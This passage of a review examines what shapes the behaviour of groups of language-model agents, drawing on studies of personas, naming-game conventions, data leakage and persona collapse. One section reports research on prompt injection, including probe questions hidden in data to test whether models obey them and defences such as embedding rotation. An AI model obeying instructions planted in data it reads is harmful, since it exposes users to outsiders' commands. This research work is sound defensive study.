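If the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the concept is probably one in which a nationality follows a name, so the model outputs "Polish". Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples, the right concept dominates the average if it is distinct enough from the others. This holds even though prompts string together sentences that don't normally follow one another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the same scheme. Pretraining supplies the concepts, and a prompt evokes a concept more strongly the more probable the prompt is under that concept.

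For an agent, the hidden concept can be a character. Suppose that John the fisher could be careful and take 10 tons, or greedy and take 20. Before anyone describes him, the weights make the greedy John three times as probable as the careful one. The designer then adds a persona line, "John cares about the village." Suppose this line is three times as likely to appear in a text about a careful John as in one about a greedy John. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the careful character get multiplied by three:

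new odds = old odds × p(line | careful) / p(line | greedy)

Suppose that Kate, another fisher, writes, "John, you have always put the lake first," and that this message is also three times as likely in a text about a careful John as in one about a greedy John. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers. The expected catch is 10 tons times the probability that John is careful, plus 20 tons times the probability that he is greedy.

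| Text in John's context | Odds, careful to greedy | Probability of careful John | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither line | 1 to 3 | 25% | 17.5 tons |
| Persona line only | 1 to 1 | 50% | 15 tons |
| Kate's message only | 1 to 1 | 50% | 15 tons |
| Both | 3 to 1 | 75% | 12.5 tons |

The persona line and the message are interchangeable here, so someone who saw only the catch could not tell which one John had received.

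The arithmetic also shows how a long conversation could wear down a persona. Suppose a stronger persona line makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the careful John, and each message from a greedy neighbour divides those odds by 1.5. After five messages the odds still slightly favour the careful John, at about 1.2 to 1. After six they are against him. Each message has only a small effect, but together they outweigh the persona line, even though it remains in the context unchanged.

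The example depends almost entirely on the assumption that the persona line and Kate's message are equally strong evidence about John, which Bayes' rule does not require. The probability of a line under each character can depend on who wrote it, and a designer's description of John might be much better evidence about him than a neighbour's compliment. If Kate's message were only 1.2 times as likely with a careful John, it would lower the expected catch from 17.5 tons to about 17.1 rather than to 15. The Bayesian reading implies that the goal and the message act on the same quantity, but how strongly each does so depends on training.

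The theory itself also warrants caution. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that this text has a fairly simple statistical structure. The experiments used small models and an artificial language. The order of the lines does not affect the arithmetic above, but the order of examples changed the results even in those small models. Post-training also changes the distribution that the theory assumes the model has learned.

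A goal sentence also fits the scheme less neatly than a persona does. "Maximise your income" gives little information about who John is. It has an effect because post-training has made probable a character who does what the designer asks. That character may respond differently to the same request from a stranger, just as a shop assistant takes instructions from the manager but only suggestions from customers. Marks and colleagues report a finding that suggests models use information about what was requested. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests made it malicious in unrelated conversations, but this did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it implied different things about the character depending on whether someone had requested it.

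### Training a model to rank its instructions

Defenders of the older distinction can point out that developers train models to give system prompts priority over other text. Wallace and colleagues (2024), for example, fine-tuned models to assign different priorities to different types of prompt, as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) mention in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* If the training works, a goal in the system prompt will function as an objective even though it enters as text. Similarly, computers store both programs and data in memory as strings of bits, yet people still distinguish between them.

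Computers can keep data from being run as instructions, but only because engineers deliberately built in that protection. Zverev and colleagues compare language models with processors that can mark a region of memory as not executable, and find no equivalent in the models. Without one, a model may carry out an instruction that it was only supposed to read, which exposes applications to instructions that outsiders plant in emails or web pages.

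To measure the separation, Zverev and colleagues move the same sentence from one place to another. Let g(instructions, data) be the model's distribution over replies, s a task, d some data for the task, and x a short extra request, which they call the probe. The separation score is the average difference D between the replies with the probe among the data and the replies with the probe among the instructions:

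sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

A model that just joined its two inputs together would score zero. D is impractical to compute for real models, so the researchers used probes with a telltale answer. In one test, the model had to classify the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the text ended by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the reply contained the word "murder", the model had answered the question instead of treating it as text to classify. The practical score is based only on the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and it measures the share of these that the model does not answer when they are in the data.

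They tested nine models on 9,160 such cases, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's turn for data. Scores ranged from 13% to 73%, and GPT-4 scored 21%. Larger models did no better than small ones. GPT-4's score rose to 95% with an added prompt telling it to follow only the instructions inside a marked block. For the seven open models, the best prompt raised the average score from 38% to 53%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 96%, but the models became less useful, and the share of probes they answered correctly when the probes were in the instruction slot fell from 68% to 50%.

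These are old models, and their low scores are weaker evidence against the reply than they seem. Developers train models to answer requests in the user's turn, so answering a question there is hardly a mistake. More importantly, the probe did not conflict with the task. GPT-4 classified the sentiment and also named the group of crows. A model that does both could still prioritize the right instruction when it can follow only one. In the fishery, a neighbour's proposal may well conflict with the goal of long-run income, and the scores provide little evidence about such cases. GPT-4's good result with a special prompt also calls for some caution, because the researchers had used GPT-4 to write part of the test.

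The argument can be challenged at an earlier step, because a model's architecture can mark instructions and data differently. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors that represent data tokens, so the same word enters the model in one form as part of an instruction and in another as part of the data. Models with this change had better separation scores, even though they were trained on ordinary instruction examples with no special attention to safety. The single channel is therefore a feature of common designs, not of language models in general. The model still has to learn in training what the rotation means, but it no longer has to work out from the words alone which kind of text it is reading.

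In the email and sentiment tasks, text in the data should ideally have no authority at all. What a designer should want is less obvious for a group of agents. Fishers who never acted on each other's proposals could not agree on a limit. They need to treat a neighbour's proposal as evidence of what the neighbour wants and will probably do, without simply obeying or ignoring it. Agents that do this can have a high separation score, but the score does not measure whether they do it.

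### Agents that slip into the other role

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied whether agents keep their roles over a whole conversation. In their main experiments, a customer agent and a seller agent, each with private goals and tools, negotiated over a hotel room, a car or a supply contract. The researchers looked for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its identity and talks or decides like its partner. In one conversation, the customer agent started speaking like the hotel and put together a package, which the hotel's agent then accepted.

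The study covered more than 2,500 conversations with 22 customer configurations, including several reasoning settings of the same models. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether it contained echoing. Its judgments matched those of human readers in 91% of a sample of 150. Echoing occurred in about 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. The deals were usually still completed, so a designer who counted only completed bookings would not notice the echoing.

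A stronger persona did little to help the models that echoed most. The plainest version only stated that the agent was a customer booking a room. The most explicit one added that the agent represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across all versions. Letting models reason before they replied lowered the average rate only slightly, from 38% to 33%.

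This is what one would expect if the prompt were just the first few lines of evidence about a character. The timing also fits, since the first slip came at turn 7.6 on average and slips became more likely as conversations went on. But the rare slips by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the two models that slipped least, came around the third or fourth turn. If partner messages gradually wore down the persona, these models should have held out longest. Their slips may have a different cause, such as a misleading opening.

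The differences between models matter more for the argument than the average. GPT-5's echoing rates were between 2% and 10% in the three kinds of negotiation, while Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed most of the time with similar prompts and partners. Whatever keeps an agent in the customer's role is in the weights, as the fourth step of the argument predicts, and it works quite well in some models. How well it works can also depend on the subject, as with GPT-4o, which echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations.

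Even when an agent does slip into its partner's role, it isn't clear that the partner's words caused the slip. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, although both had a partner to copy. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training favours business roles. If so, a customer agent that starts talking like the hotel's agent may be drifting towards the role that training favours, and the conversation may only give it time to do so. In these negotiations the partner's role and the model's habitual role are nearly the same, so both explanations predict the same slip. Pairing two customer agents, or giving the agent a partner whose role is far from that of a helpful business, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

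The most effective remedy was to make the agent state its role in a separate field every time it replied. With this format, echoing fell to 9% across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested. That figure is not directly comparable with the overall averages, because the test excluded the Gemini models, including the one that echoed most. Either view of the prompt can explain the result, since restating the role just before the reply might give the model new evidence about the character or remind it of an instruction it already ranks highly.

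### Moving one sentence

An experiment could decide between them by moving a sentence from an agent's goal to a peer's message and checking whether its effect changes. Zverev and colleagues did this for stray questions in a single reply. The fishery experiment would need a sentence that makes sense in both places, such as "Each fisher should take no more than ten tons this month." Four groups of runs would put the sentence in John's goal, in a message from Kate, in both places, or in neither. Everything else in John's context would stay fixed, and the first measurement would be his next catch, before his choice could influence what anyone else writes.

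Goals usually come at the top of the context and messages near the end, so a difference in their effects might reflect position rather than authority. The experimenter would have to vary position and authority independently, for example by repeating the goal at the end in some runs and quoting Kate near the top in others.

The sentence should also conflict with something else in the text. If John's goal is to earn as much as he can and Kate asks for restraint, the experimenter can swap the two and see whether John follows the same content or whatever is in the goal slot. An agent that always follows the goal slot has an objective in a useful sense, regardless of how the text got there. If John behaves the same after the swap, "objective" is just the designer's name for some of the words. The example of Alice's apples is a reason to run the test for several months as well, since a goal should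 last beyond the conversation in which a neighbour made a request, and should remain after the neighbour leaves.

The answer will probably differ between models, and perhaps between prompts for the same model. GPT-4's score for separating instructions from data went from 21% to 95% when the researchers added a few sentences to the prompt telling it which text to obey.

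## The view that training explains what the group does

A goal or a neighbour's message can only bring out behaviour that the weights make possible. Some researchers go further and suspect that training explains most of what a group does. Language models' training data includes papers and textbooks about shared fisheries, social conventions and game theory. When agents agree on a catch limit or a common word, they may be repeating a result from that data, and the messages they exchange may have little effect on the outcome.

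The narrow form of this view is a charge of data leakage. Leakage normally means that researchers test a model on questions whose answers were in its training text. Here the leaked answer would be the published outcome of the experiment. A broader form attributes the group's behavior to the trained prior as a whole, including habits that no paper ever reported and that would not count as leakage, such as a preference for one letter of the alphabet.

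### A game of matching letters

The main dispute about leakage concerns a game in which agents try to say the same letter. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. The code repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's context contains the rules and a record of its last five encounters, including both letters, the payoffs and its score. The code shuffles the list for each agent at every encounter, so a letter's position in the list can't make it win.

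The prompt doesn't mention a group. It describes the rules of a game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the model has to say what Player 1 should pick, as a spectator might.

The experiments used Claude-3.5-Sonnet and the instruction-tuned, 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. Groups of each model settled on a shared letter. Llama-2 groups took longer than the others, which agreed by the 15th round of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

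A simple mathematical model of the game, with no language model in it, produces a similar curve, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In published measurements, Llama-3.1 agents repeated a letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Any agents that follow a rule like that and meet at random will tend to converge on one letter. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that when agents all behave alike, researchers can often derive the group's outcome mathematically, and it is then unclear what a simulation adds.

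### Why some letters win more often

The choice of letter is harder to explain. All the letters are equally good, so each should win about equally often over many runs, but some won far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A". This is a simple case of individual bias, because agents overwhelmingly picked "A" even before interacting with each other.

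Individual bias did not explain every case. With ten letters that did not include "A", Llama-2 and Claude agents had no detectable preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured certain letters. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. They collected 10,000 first choices from each model (5,000 from Llama-3), and no model's choices differed significantly from an even split. Groups of every model still had a collective bias towards one of the two letters.

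The table shows what a Llama-3.1 agent chooses in its third encounter, after each possible history. The mirror-image history is the same one with Q and M swapped, so an agent with no preference between the letters would have equal numbers in each row.

| The agent's first two encounters | Chooses M | Chooses Q after the mirror-image history |
|---|---|---|
| Played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
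| Played Q and saw M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and saw M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Averaged over all eight histories, the agent chooses M 56.3% of the time. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the first row. An agent that has failed twice usually adopts its last partner's choice if that choice was M, but not if it was Q. Agents that favour M then meet others that have had more encounters and also favour it, so the preference grows.

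Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias can emerge among agents that are unbiased in isolation, which is true if "in isolation" means "with an empty memory". But an experimenter could show a single agent the history in the first row and find the preference without running a group. The preference is in the weights, and interaction produces the histories that bring it out and then amplifies it, so collective bias is a joint effect of the trained prior and the interaction context. Experiments from 2026 vary the size of the group to test whether such single-agent measurements are enough to predict its choice.

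Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds on to its letter. They filled every agent's memory with successes on one letter, then added "committed" agents that always chose the other. They counted a convention as overturned when 95% of recent encounters were matches again. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% for Llama-3 (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama-2. The letter that groups already favoured was harder to overturn. Llama-3.1 groups that began with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

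### The leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. One concerns a rule in the code that, after a successful match, removes every word except the matched one from an agent's stock. The rule itself makes later matches on that word more likely, and they consider it trivial that the model picks it again.

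The other objection is that the models may recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models a description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and they checked its marking by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one option. GPT-4.1's own answer was right on all three questions, though it did not call the setup a naming game.

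Barrie and Törnberg argue that agents forming a convention and agents acting out what players usually do in coordination games would behave identically, so researchers cannot tell from the runs which is happening. Disguising the options with unusual characters would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. A completely new game would help, but it would have to be a credible model of human behaviour that interests researchers. The alternative would be strict control over the training data. They mention methods that look for relevant features inside a model or measure how predictable a prompt is to the model, but say it is an open question whether these would work for simulations. They add that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students reach the equilibrium their textbooks predict more often than other people do.

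Barrie and Törnberg's questions were rather leading, since asking how a game "will converge globally" suggests that it will. A model could also answer well without having read about coordination games, because the prompt includes the payoffs of 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. And a model that can name the game when asked might not use that knowledge when it plays. These points weaken the evidence for leakage, but Barrie and Törnberg claim only that nobody has ruled it out.

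### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that agreement within a pair differs from agreement in a group, since different pairs may settle on different letters and so delay agreement across the group. They also argue that the rule treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why groups settle on M rather than Q.

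The last argument seems decisive for collective bias. For convergence, a weaker version of the objection still holds, because agents that each follow a simple rule reach consensus whether the rule comes from the code or the model. Most of the rule seems to come from the model. In the single-agent measurements, Llama-3.1 still chose the other letter up to 1% of the time after a match, so nothing was forcing it to repeat its choice.

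The reply's best point about leakage is that there is no answer to leak. A model could learn from the literature on conventions that groups converge, but not which letter they converge on. Ashery and colleagues say they chose a game with equivalent options for this reason. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices in that game.

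They also asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every model always answered that there was one opponent. The strategy that GPT-4.1 described to Barrie and Törnberg, in which players lock in their first success, would leave a group stuck with several letters. The agents in the experiment instead gave up letters that had stopped working. This is good evidence that the agents were not acting out a known group result, but their individual rule could still have come from the literature. "Repeat what worked, otherwise follow your partner" is ordinary advice for a two-player game, and agents who follow it while being paired at random can reach consensus without any of them expecting to.

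When committed minorities were introduced, the groups switched conventions, so the agents were responding to their context. A model following a script towards one letter would have ignored the dissenters, as would a model applying the textbook advice to stick with a winning convention. But this only rules out a rigid script, because an agent that has learned to follow its partner after a failure can also switch.

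The size of the minorities is better evidence against leakage. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. A model reproducing this literature should produce thresholds near those figures, rather than 2% or 67%. The spread from 2% to 67% also makes it hard to accept the reply's claim that the tipping points matched human experiments and theory.

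Llama-3.1's spontaneous change of letter may be the hardest result for the leakage account to explain. Every agent remembered only successes, and all the advice about coordination games is to keep doing what has worked. Other models did not switch under the same rules, which suggests that the cause is something particular to Llama-3.1's weights. The result therefore supports the broader view that training matters, even though it counts against the leakage account.

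Ashery and colleagues add that when a model recognises a game, this does not prove that it uses what it has read about the game, since the prompt may override that knowledge. They concede that this is hard to test conclusively. They also cite prisoner's dilemma experiments in which language models behaved neither like typical people nor like players who knew the trick of the game.

Leakage therefore remains a possible explanation of why the agents repeat successes and follow their partners, and so of why groups converge, but it does not explain well which letter they choose. The equivalence that Barrie and Törnberg describe holds only for someone who watches finished models play. An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by training one model with the literature on conventions and another without it.

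Removing that literature would be harder than deleting a few papers. *Soft contamination* searched the open training corpus of the model Olmo 3 for passages with the same content as test questions but different wording. Ordinary filters, which look for shared strings of words, miss such passages. The study found them for 76% of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another. Someone could search an open corpus for descriptions of the naming game in the same way, but not Claude's training text, which is not public.

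### How often models recognise the experiment

The naming game is one case among many. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audits studies that use groups of language-model agents to simulate social behaviour. It looks for six flaws. PIMMUR is an acronym for the principles that would avoid them.

| Principle | Flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents are copies with no distinct traits | Members of a social network differ only in name and number of friends |
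| Interaction | The researcher writes the other agents' behaviour | A prompt says that ten others have chosen A |
| Memory | Agents keep nothing from earlier turns | Agents pass on a rumour by rephrasing the last message |
| Minimal control | The prompt asks for the result | Agents read that they should show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Agents can infer what the experiment is about | Agents receive a full list of who is friends with whom |
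| Realism | Researchers check results against a theory, not human data | A mathematical model of network growth serves as the standard |

The revised paper of January 2026 reports that 90.7% of 42 studies had at least one flaw, but no whole number of studies out of 42 gives that percentage. Zhou and colleagues could evaluate only 34 of the 42, and three of those met all six principles, so 31 of 34, or 91.2%, had at least one flaw. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, since about nine in ten were flawed either way.

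In a test for unawareness, five models were given each study's instructions and asked what the experiment was about. They answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. All five recognised GovSim, which supplies much of the evidence about prompts and models. But recognising a commons dilemma is not enough to determine what an agent does, because the literature contains both groups that ruined a shared resource and groups that managed it well. Groups of GPT-4o, one of the five models, still did much worse on the pasture than in the fishery.

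The same five models rated the instructions as steering agents too strongly in 65.3% of cases. This figure is probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues found the models stricter than human readers, partly because the models classified personality traits as steering even when the traits served only to make the agents differ.

Steering and recognition also support different views. When a prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias and they do, the prompt is the cause. Zhou and colleagues reran a study in which false news spreads among 30 GPT-3.5 agents, removing only that instruction, and the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Changing the prompt changed what the agents believed, and this effect does not require the model to have read any social science.

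Their rerun of an experiment on social balance bears more directly on training. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory, relations among three people are stable, or balanced, if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later extension also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original experiment, groups of three agents read who liked whom and then updated their own attitudes. Agents often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. In the rerun, agents had distinct personalities and had to infer the relations from five rounds of conversation, and only 34.4% of the groups were balanced.

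The references to Heider are the clearest sign in these studies that agents were using published theory. The fall to 34.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because hiding the relations made the theory harder to recognise and also withheld information the agents needed to balance the group. Agents that misread who is friends with whom will often produce an unbalanced group by mistake. A cleaner test would leave the relations visible and tell some agents that the theory is wrong, or hide the relations and describe the theory.

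Making recognition harder did not always make the social phenomenon disappear. In a simulation of how social networks grow, agents could first see how many friends everyone had. When they had to talk to each other instead, the distribution of friend counts came closer to Twitter's, and the fit to the expected curve improved from an R² of 0.56 to 0.93.

### Conversations with no task

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or reward, so they had no experiment to recognise. The main runs used five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs per model. The researchers converted each ten rounds of text into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured the cosine distance between vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they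 are at right angles.

The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote moved little, a pattern Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved about 0.14 further.

The conversation narrowed only slightly over the runs, less than the word "collapse" suggests. A separate score for the range of meanings within a stretch of text fell by 0.02, while the gap between people and models on a similar score was 0.31. The two comparisons divide the text differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of the narrowness was there early on and that talking added relatively little.

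A single model that kept reading and continuing its own text showed a similar pattern of some early movement followed by slowing, so the slowing does not require other agents. Kong and colleagues suggest that it happens because a model's output becomes part of its next input, which makes frequent phrases more frequent and rare ones disappear. They found some support for this inside Llama-3-8B, where parts of the network that copy earlier sequences became more active during the conversation.

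The study also tested 13 kinds of intervention, such as mixing models from different companies, adding agents, changing the prompts and inserting random text every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of meanings. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs differ more, but only because each run degenerated into its own nonsense. These results suggest that none of the interventions works well, but with three runs for most conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

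The direction of the conversations depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6-Luna groups moved towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 groups moved towards individualist language. Late in the runs, a classifier could still identify which model had written the text. The loop may explain why a conversation settles down, but differences in training are needed to explain why the result varies by model.

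### Personas that give similar answers

If agents are alike before they meet, a researcher may mistake their similarity for conformity. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike agents are without any interaction. The researchers wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona. The researchers then compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

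Coverage, the share of the human respondents who have at least one simulated persona giving answers close to theirs, ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the models. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, but its answers varied in only about half as many independent ways as the human answers did. Adding more personas hardly helped. The most extreme case was CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, which gave the neutral answer 84% of the time.

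Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse, though the personas still differed in some ways. Most models exaggerated the traits they had specific instructions about, so personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level far more than groups of people do. Other attributes almost disappeared. In questions about moral dilemmas, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. When personas introduced themselves, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time but their social class only 23%. A designer who gives agents different politics and social classes may therefore change their behaviour very little, even if their prompts differ a good deal.

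The collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave very uniform answers on the personality test but the widest range of answers on the moral questions. This makes it hard to describe a model's prior with a single diversity score.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar tendency for language models to act as an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked whether agents varied as much as people. Most of the studies that checked found that agents varied less. Comparing averages alone would not reveal this, since a group of nearly identical agents can have the same average as a varied human population.

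### Pretraining or post-training

A model could have learned about coordination games in pretraining and acquired its habit of agreeing with people in post-training. To find out which stage causes a group's behaviour, researchers would have to run the same group with a base model and with its instruction-tuned version.

Ashery and colleagues report that their naming-game results also hold in models without fine-tuning. If so, a model does not need post-training to form conventions or develop a collective bias. Post-training could still change which letter wins or how many committed agents it takes to overturn it.

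The other experiments are less informative about which stage of training matters. Kong and colleagues tested two "uncensored" models, which other developers had trained to refuse fewer requests, and the conversations still collapsed. They also altered the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that it complied with others 58% less often on a test, but the conversation didn't become more varied. This counts against agreeableness and safety training as the main causes. But these models had still been through other post-training, so the experiments don't show what a base model would do.

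Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after extra training for role-play. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.64 to 0.56, and to 0.38 in a related model that also received reinforcement learning. This kind of post-training can therefore make personas more alike. All the models had already been through ordinary post-training, so the comparison can't show how much coverage they had lost before the role-play training.

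The study left out base models because they do not reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. A base model might give varied answers only because it ignored the persona. The fishery has the same problem, since its agents' catches are informative only if the agents follow a page of instructions.

The naming game is better suited to the comparison because the task can be written as ordinary text for a model to continue. An experimenter could give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same log of past rounds, ending just before the next letter. The experimenter would first measure how often each model chooses M after the two failures that produced most of the bias in Llama-3.1. If the base model has the same preference, it came from pretraining. If the preference appears only later, the experimenter could test versions saved between post-training stages to find where it began.

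Researchers can also change the prior deliberately, as Kumar and colleagues did by training a model on invented articles and forum threads. This resembled pretraining in that the model learned from documents about the world, but it came after post-training. The experiment shows that training on documents about how people behave can change what a group does. It doesn't show whether the original models got their habits the same way, and their developers have mostly not published the training text.

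## The view that the causes are real but cannot be given shares

Llama-3.1's preference for the letter M was in its weights, but it showed mainly after an agent had failed to match twice. Neither the training nor the history alone explains the group's choice. Ferrarotti and colleagues treat such cases as typical. They argue that a group's behaviour comes from the interplay between what the models bring with them and their social context, and they call for an "interactionist paradigm" to study it.

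A stronger claim is that when causes combine in this way, nobody can say how much each contributed. Ferrarotti and colleagues do not make this claim, and in their conclusion they even call for benchmarks that isolate the contributions of the two sides. The best argument for the stronger claim comes from genetics and is about fifty years older than their paper.

### Person and situation

The interactionist terms "person" and "situation" come from a debate in psychology over whether people's stable traits or their circumstances explain what they do. For a language-model agent, Ferrarotti and colleagues treat the trained prior, including the effects of post-training, as the person, and the prompt and interaction history as the situation. In the fishery, John's persona and his goal of long-run income would therefore belong to the situation, along with Kate's messages, and only the weights would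 count as the person. This is a little odd, since the persona is the text that describes who John is. Dividing person from situation also cannot settle whether the goal or the neighbours mattered more, because both belong to the situation.

The debate among psychologists began with Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel observed that a trait measured by questionnaire usually correlated at only 0.2 to 0.3 with what people did. Funder (2009) recalls in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that writers then often attributed everything the trait did not explain to the situation, without measuring any situation. This was a mistake because the unexplained part also includes chance and any joint effect of trait and situation.

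Funder considers the person-situation debate long over. He rejects the idea that persons and situations compete for a fixed amount of importance, and thinks it is a misuse of the analysis of variance to look for the stronger one. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right about different things. Traits poorly predict what somebody does at a given moment, but they predict well how that person typically acts over a long time. Similarly, a model's habits might be obvious in its average catch over fifty runs but hardly visible in its catch for one month.

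Psychologists have also tried to measure the joint effects. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016), a review, defines them by a formula:

joint effect = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average

Suppose a woman is calm when she gives a speech or goes on a first date, but very anxious at funerals. Her anxiety at a funeral is higher than would be predicted from her own average and the average for funerals, and the excess is the joint effect. Across 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in various situations, joint effects accounted for 17% of the variance, differences between people for 8% and differences between situations for 7%.

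Krahe's *Situation cognition and coherence in personality* describes two other counts, both from the 1970s, that disagree with each other. Bowers cited eleven studies in which the joint effects of person and situation accounted for much more of the variance than either alone. Sarason, Smith and Diener reviewed 102 studies and found that joint effects accounted for less than either. The choice of sample may explain part of the disagreement. Furnham and Jaspars pointed out that researchers can practically fix the result in advance by choosing people who are very alike or situations that are very different. Also, a researcher who observes each person only once in each situation cannot tell a joint effect from chance variation.

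### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that language-model agents, unlike agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, learn no new individual behaviour when they meet. The group's behaviour can still be new, which they call second-order emergence. The usual measures in multi-agent reinforcement learning, such as total reward and speed of convergence, give little insight into how prior knowledge affects a group, so the researchers want tests that measure the effects of that knowledge, the prompt and the conversation history.

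Ferrarotti and colleagues answer three objections to this programme. La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of language models lack real social behaviour, and that developers should pretrain models alongside other agents and follow established multi-agent principles. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that their own question, how agents with prior knowledge behave together, would remain however the models were trained. That seems right, since social pretraining would only change the agents' prior.

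Another objection is that models trained on similar data towards similar preferences all behave alike, so their situation would have little effect. The reply is that identical agents can still produce different group outcomes, and that researchers have observed a range of conventions and patterns of polarisation. But this variety does not show that any particular feature of the context matters, because random pairing alone can lead two identical groups to settle on different letters.

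The remaining objection is that the agents still fail at simple tasks and that a single agent often does better than a group. Ferrarotti and colleagues answer that failures also need explaining, and that people are already deploying such groups. This is a good reason to study the groups, but it doesn't affect whether the causes can be given shares.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin addressed that question for genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He writes that if two men lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It would be just as absurd to credit so many inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

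Scientists usually get around this by asking about differences instead. They take a whole population and ask how much of the variation in height goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. For groups of agents, the same method splits the outcome of each run into four parts:

outcome − overall average = prompt deviation + context deviation + joint effect + chance

The prompt deviation is how far the average outcome with that prompt lies from the overall average, and the context deviation is defined the same way. A factor's variance share is the variance of its term divided by the total variance.

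Lewontin objects that every term in this equation is built from averages over a particular population. The average for a prompt is taken over the contexts that occurred with it, weighted by how often each occurred. If the mix of contexts changes, the average changes, and so do the shares. He therefore calls the analysis "local" and its apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

He thinks researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For a single language-model agent, the policy is already such a table. For a group, the table would list the average outcome for each combination of model, prompt and the features of the interaction context that the experimenter can set.

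### The same agents with different shares

An invented example with two prompts and two contexts shows how much the mixture matters. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 20% | 20% |
| Second prompt | 20% | 80% |

The second prompt works only in the second context. This might happen if the prompt tells agents to keep their agreements, but their neighbours have proposed one only in the second context.

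Suppose first that all four combinations are equally common, and leave chance aside. The overall average is 35%. Runs with the first prompt average 20% and runs with the second average 50%, so each lies 15 points from the overall average, and the variance due to the prompt is 15² = 225. The contexts have the same averages, which gives another 225. For the combination that cooperates, the joint effect is

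80 − 50 − 50 + 35 = 15

It is also 15 points, up or down, in the other three cells, so its variance is again 225. The total variance is 675, and the prompt, the context and their joint effect each account for a third of it.

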